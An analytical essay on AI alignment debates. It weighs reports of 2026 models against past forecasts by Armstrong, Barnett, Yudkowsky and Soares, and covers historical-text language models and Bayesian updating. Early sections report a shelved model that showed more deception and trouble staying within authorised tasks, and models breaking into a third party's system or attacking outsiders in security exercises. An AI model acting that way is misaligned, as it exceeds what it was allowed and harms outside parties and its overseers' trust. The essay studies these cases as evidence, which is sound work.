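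Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This supports the view that companies will catch bad models before selling them. But it counts against the claim that models simply get better at following intentions as developers train them harder, as does Mythos 5. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

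### What ordinary use cannot reveal

Most interactions with these systems involve nothing like a break-in. After its first disclosures, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant and found no further cases as severe as the four. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

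A clean record like this puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate in the situations it covers. Suppose an agent completes a million ordinary tasks without a serious failure. If failures occurred at random in more than about three tasks per million, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. But an agent that attacks outsiders in 60% of impossible security exercises would have the same clean record if the million tasks included no such exercises. More capable systems will get harder tasks, more access and longer periods without supervision, so their work will include more situations that today's record doesn't cover.

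A model can also behave well because it lacks the ability to do harm. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in the institute's 100 scenarios, their main stated reason was a practical obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe if judged only by attempts to deliver malicious code, since neither made any, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A stronger version of GPT-5.5 with the same dispositions might find a way past the obstacles. Users can't see this difference in reasons, because no attack happens in either case.

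Users also see only the models that companies choose to release, so the public record leaves out models like GPT-6.1 Astra. And once systems are better than people at a task, a lack of reported failures may mean only that nobody could recognise the mistakes. For example, if an AI's idea of flourishing differed from ours only in plans too complicated for people to evaluate, its users would report that it understood them very well.

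Garriga-Alonso hopes to learn from repeated failures, but this requires people to find the failures while they can still fix them. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. Anthropic missed the break-in in its first search and found it only in August, although the model had left a full written record and never tried to hide what it had done.

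## Forecasts checked against later results

People can reconcile almost any view of alignment with a result they already know, but a forecast written beforehand is harder to adjust. Several people in this dispute made forecasts that have since been tested. Some also proposed tests that nobody could run at the time but that researchers have begun to try.

### A plateau near human ability

In 2020 Armstrong expected the GPT models to stop improving at or near the best human level. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, he considered two ways a language model might write like a person. It could have a full model of people and their surroundings, built up from physics, which he called *M*ₚ, or a simplified model of how people produce text, *M*ₛ, with no hard science in it. GPT-3 already wrote well, and it hardly seemed plausible that it was modelling people from the electrons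 up, so *M*ₛ was apparently enough.

Training would lead from *M*ₛ to *M*ₚ only if *M*ₚ did significantly better and the small steps towards it also improved the model enough for training to follow them. Armstrong thought the steps were the main problem. Someone who improves a bicycle through small changes is unlikely to end up with an aeroplane, because adding half a wing makes the bicycle worse. He concluded that the GPT models would neither need to ground their symbols nor be able to, and that this would limit them to roughly human ability.

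In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond that limit. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the results. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials.

Armstrong was probably mistaken about what training would reward. If it rewards only human-like text, *M*ₛ may well be enough. But he listed reinforcement learning among the things that could push a model further, and developers have since used it heavily. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check proofs and reject one that sounds like a mathematician's but contains an error. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), a Google DeepMind system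 solved nine open problems posed by Erdős by combining language models with the proof checker Lean. Theorems also vary widely in difficulty, so a model in training can improve gradually, in the small steps that Armstrong thought were missing.

The choice between *M*ₛ and *M*ₚ also left out the models in between. A model can learn a lot of number theory, and then some chemistry, without simulating electrons. Even plain text prediction rewards this to some extent, because a model predicting a chemist's report of a boiling point must have learned the value or be able to work it out, while the chemist can read it off a thermometer.

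The forecast about ability failed, but that doesn't show that the models' symbols were grounded. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist points out that a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, while a theory of physics can be mathematically sound and still not describe our universe. The definition of a prime number fixes what "prime" stands for, and a proof checker can detect whether a model uses the word correctly. Training against such a checker should ground the word, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, but nobody has a checker for "consent" or "flourishing".

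The mathematical results undermine one reassuring implication of Armstrong's forecast, that a model with ungrounded symbols would also be fairly weak. A system may be far better than people at subjects where answers can be checked reliably while the words that state its goals are no better grounded than before.

### Relativity from old books

Armstrong also proposed feeding GPT-3 all the physics papers up to 1904, perhaps without those of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, to see whether it or a successor could produce special and general relativity. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if one did, because he thought it would require a grounded understanding of physics.

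Leaving out Lorentz matters because he had already published much of the mathematics of special relativity. His equations give the time *t*′ for an observer moving at speed *v* as

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *t* and *x* are the time and place of an event for someone at rest and *c* is the speed of light. If a spaceship travels at 60% of the speed of light for ten years by clocks on Earth, the formula gives eight years on board. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, recounts that Henri Poincaré had called *t*′ a fictitious time, whereas Einstein took it to be time "plain and simple". Much of Einstein's contribution was therefore to extend an old concept to a setting where its usual definition had broken down. A model that had read Lorentz would have the equation and would still need to make that extension.

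GPT-3 couldn't have taken the test as Armstrong described it, because its training text already contained relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much that later knowledge matters. The researchers showed a model pairs of rival explanations, some from the history of science and some invented, and asked which of the two reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the real names were attached, but in only 48%, about chance, when the names were disguised. Even with disguised names, it identified relativity every time, because the square root in the formula gave it away.

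A cleaner method is to train a new model on old text alone. Michael Hla built two models this way, GPT-1900 and GPT-1905. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went further in *Introducing talkie*, training a model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows each model's size and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Most questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

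| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | – | 51.6% |

Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, attempted a version of the test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 has to find general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues mention the attempt but still find no case of an AI successfully introducing a new principle in physics. This provides very little evidence about Armstrong's claim, because Hla's model does no better than guessing on school science and was unlikely to find relativity whether or not its symbols were grounded.

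A success would have been hard to trust too, because later knowledge gets into the training text. According to the documentation for one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his standard GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, so he also trained a stricter version. Another variant, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, a period that includes Lorentz's 1904 paper. The training text for *GPT-1905*, the model closest to Armstrong's cutoff, also covers Lorentz's theory of the electron.

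Scanned books also leak later information through library stamps, donors' notes and modern editors' credits. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and it learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Turning such a model into a chatbot can introduce more modern information, since developers usually use modern examples or modern AI judges, as the talkie team did. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by rejecting any training answer with words that did not appear in its pre-1913 source, apart from common function words and small variations in form.

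talkie can't take Armstrong's test at all, because Einstein published both theories before 1930. Its developers instead tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language some sixty years younger than its training text. They gave it a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They also found that larger historical models did slowly but steadily better.

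Scanning errors also make old text less useful for training. When the talkie team trained models on the output of conventional scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter procedure. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and the system would receive only knowledge that predates it. This would prevent developers from steering a model towards relativity, perhaps unintentionally, through their choice of prompts and extra training.

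### Whether a language model could make Einstein's leap

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, expects that current language models would fail even if someone solved these practical problems. He thinks they could not come up with the assumptions from which Einstein derived general relativity. He accepts that a modern model given those assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even avoid the mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years.

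Zahavy's main reason is that Newton's theory of gravity left almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies fall alike whatever their mass. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to change its model of space and time. Einstein started by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. Zahavy concludes that such leaps need a simulation of physical experience, and he hopes AI systems trained in interactive simulated worlds will provide it. He treats mathematics separately because its objects are formal systems, so AI's new mathematical results are not counterexamples to his claim.

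This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it has a gap because prediction error isn't the only sign that a theory needs replacing. Einstein was also bothered by the conflict between Newton's action at a distance and the field theories of electromagnetism, and Zahavy agrees that an AI searching for inconsistencies could plausibly find a conflict of that kind. Einstein's thought experiment can also be stated in one sentence, and the books of 1904 contain many descriptions of people falling, though perhaps a model can't use them as Einstein used his imagination. A much stronger historical model would help to settle this, but talkie was still among the largest such models in September 2026.

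Modern models are very good at physics when someone else has chosen the question. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found that only 12 contained a physics error by the model. On one benchmark, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94% once the researchers removed faulty questions and allowed four attempts at each. Shalyt and colleagues suspect that models lack the skill of judging which strange idea deserves years of work, a judgment physicists rarely write down. If so, the obstacle is scientific taste and has little to do with symbol grounding.

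### GPT-4 and human values

A similar argument has gone on about values. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in an online post that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should become more optimistic about alignment, because GPT-4 could already do value identification, which they had expected to be hard. Value identification is the task of producing an explicit function that people can use to separate good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett didn't accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

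GPT-4 states value judgments when asked, whereas an AI that only understood human values might misstate them or not state them at all. Barnett thought GPT-4's judgments were approaching those of an average person. In principle, a developer could therefore use the model to specify the human values that a more powerful system would be told to follow. Barnett added that this would not make any system care about those values.

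Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting the right thing into a superintelligence's preferences, and that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get one to predict what people would approve of. He had emphasised the complexity of human values because, if training shapes preferences unreliably, it is more dangerous to need a thousand details right than to need one. Soares said that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding concepts that stay good when something powerful optimises for them, not resolving everyday dilemmas, such as how to help a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre.

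Barnett thought this understated the ability of GPT-4, which handled far subtler moral questions than the flat tyre. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed a test much like Armstrong's, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to think of an indirect answer, such as telling the machines to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He regarded this as only a partial test of the ability he cared about. Models like talkie, which struggle with one-line programs, are not yet capable enough for it.

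Other participants argued about how much information it takes to specify values. If a model contains a million concepts and one of them is the intended concept of a good outcome, picking it out takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, however complicated the concept is. By this reasoning, "ask GPT what is good" is a very short description of human values. A sceptic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders answered that a stranger is slow to reach and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

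That is a fair answer about speed and context, but it doesn't address Soares's worry, because reward models and KataGo also did well until another system searched for their mistakes.

One commenter thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people report when asked, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant what people would arrive at after a long, idealised process of reflection that included new ideas and arguments. GPT-4 is good evidence about values in Barnett's sense, but it could hardly be evidence about values in the other sense, because nobody knows the answers it would have to match.

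Barnett accepted much of this, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised starting with AI systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harmful side effects. Such a system needs only an ordinary understanding of what people want, and Yudkowsky's side had described even that as hard to convey. I think this is the strongest part of Barnett's case.

### What the older texts predicted

The older texts support both sides. In 2017, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work published a technical agenda that compared specifying values to identifying cats in pictures. Nobody can write down a rule that identifies cats, but a system can learn to identify them from examples, and it might learn values the same way. The agenda also warned that understanding a goal isn't enough. People have worked out that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Yudkowsky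 is therefore right that the distinction between understanding a goal and caring about it was part of the argument long before GPT-4.

But that was only part of the argument. In a talk the same year, Soares discussed the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. He said most of the critical work lay in designing a process that learns values well and in connecting the optimiser to the values that process learns. A listener would reasonably have expected learning values to be a serious obstacle, even for simple household tasks. Language models made it much easier than that for familiar cases, so Barnett is right that some part of the view should be revised.

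One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has conceded a related mistake, that neither of them expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at science in general. This is the clearest failed forecast in the exchange. The order matters because developers can now use language models for safety work years before a superintelligence exists. Critics asked why this didn't count as solving a major part of the problem. The reply was that a new tool is not a solution, and that someone still had to show how to use it.

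Yudkowsky made the prediction closest to concept extrapolation in a 2008 essay. He said the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. People haven't imagined most of the borderline cases that the future will contain, and would have to argue about them to decide. GPT-4's answers in 2023 didn't test this, because its users asked about cases that people could already judge.

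Barnett forecast that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. This has held up well in ordinary use. But in the security exercises of 2026, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though it could usually say that this was wrong, which looks more like a dramatic failure. Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasised this kind of failure, though one badly behaved model doesn't show that models can't be trained to care.

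Another of their side's claims has held up less well. In a related discussion, one of them argued that an AI with half of human values would be under no pressure to acquire the other half, because abilities tend to come together but values don't. A critic answered that training would supply the pressure, since a model that has learned not to lie would next learn the exceptions. The emergent misalignment experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that, at least in language models, character traits do occur together. But the best evidence concerns bad traits, so it is weaker evidence that a model trained to be honest would also become kind.

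### Putting numbers on the disagreement

John Wentworth's estimate of roughly one in ten, at best, for alignment by default is one of the few explicit probabilities in this debate. Events haven't settled it, but we can ask how later results should change it. Bayes' rule gives the change as

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(result | default works) / *P*(result | default fails).

A 10% chance that alignment by default works is odds of 1 to 9. If a result is three times as likely when alignment by default works as when it fails, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the result is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 10%.

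Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about that ratio for GPT-4's moral judgement. Yudkowsky says he expected AI to predict human approval whether or not alignment was easy, which puts the ratio near 1. Barnett thinks people who expected specification to be hard should have found GPT-4 surprising, which puts it well above 1. Based on the texts from 2016 and 2017, I would put it somewhat above 1, mostly because usable moral judgement arrived so early.

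Soares put picking something worth optimising for at less than 20% of the problem, but progress on it could still change the overall chance of success a lot in relative terms. Suppose that a good outcome requires both a correct specification and an AI that pursues it. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a correct specification, and a 10% chance that the AI would pursue it if it were correct, would put the chance of success at 5%. If language models raised the chance of a correct specification to 90%, the chance of success would rise to 9%. Barnett could fairly say that the chance of success had nearly doubled, and Soares that failure was still about ten times as likely as success.
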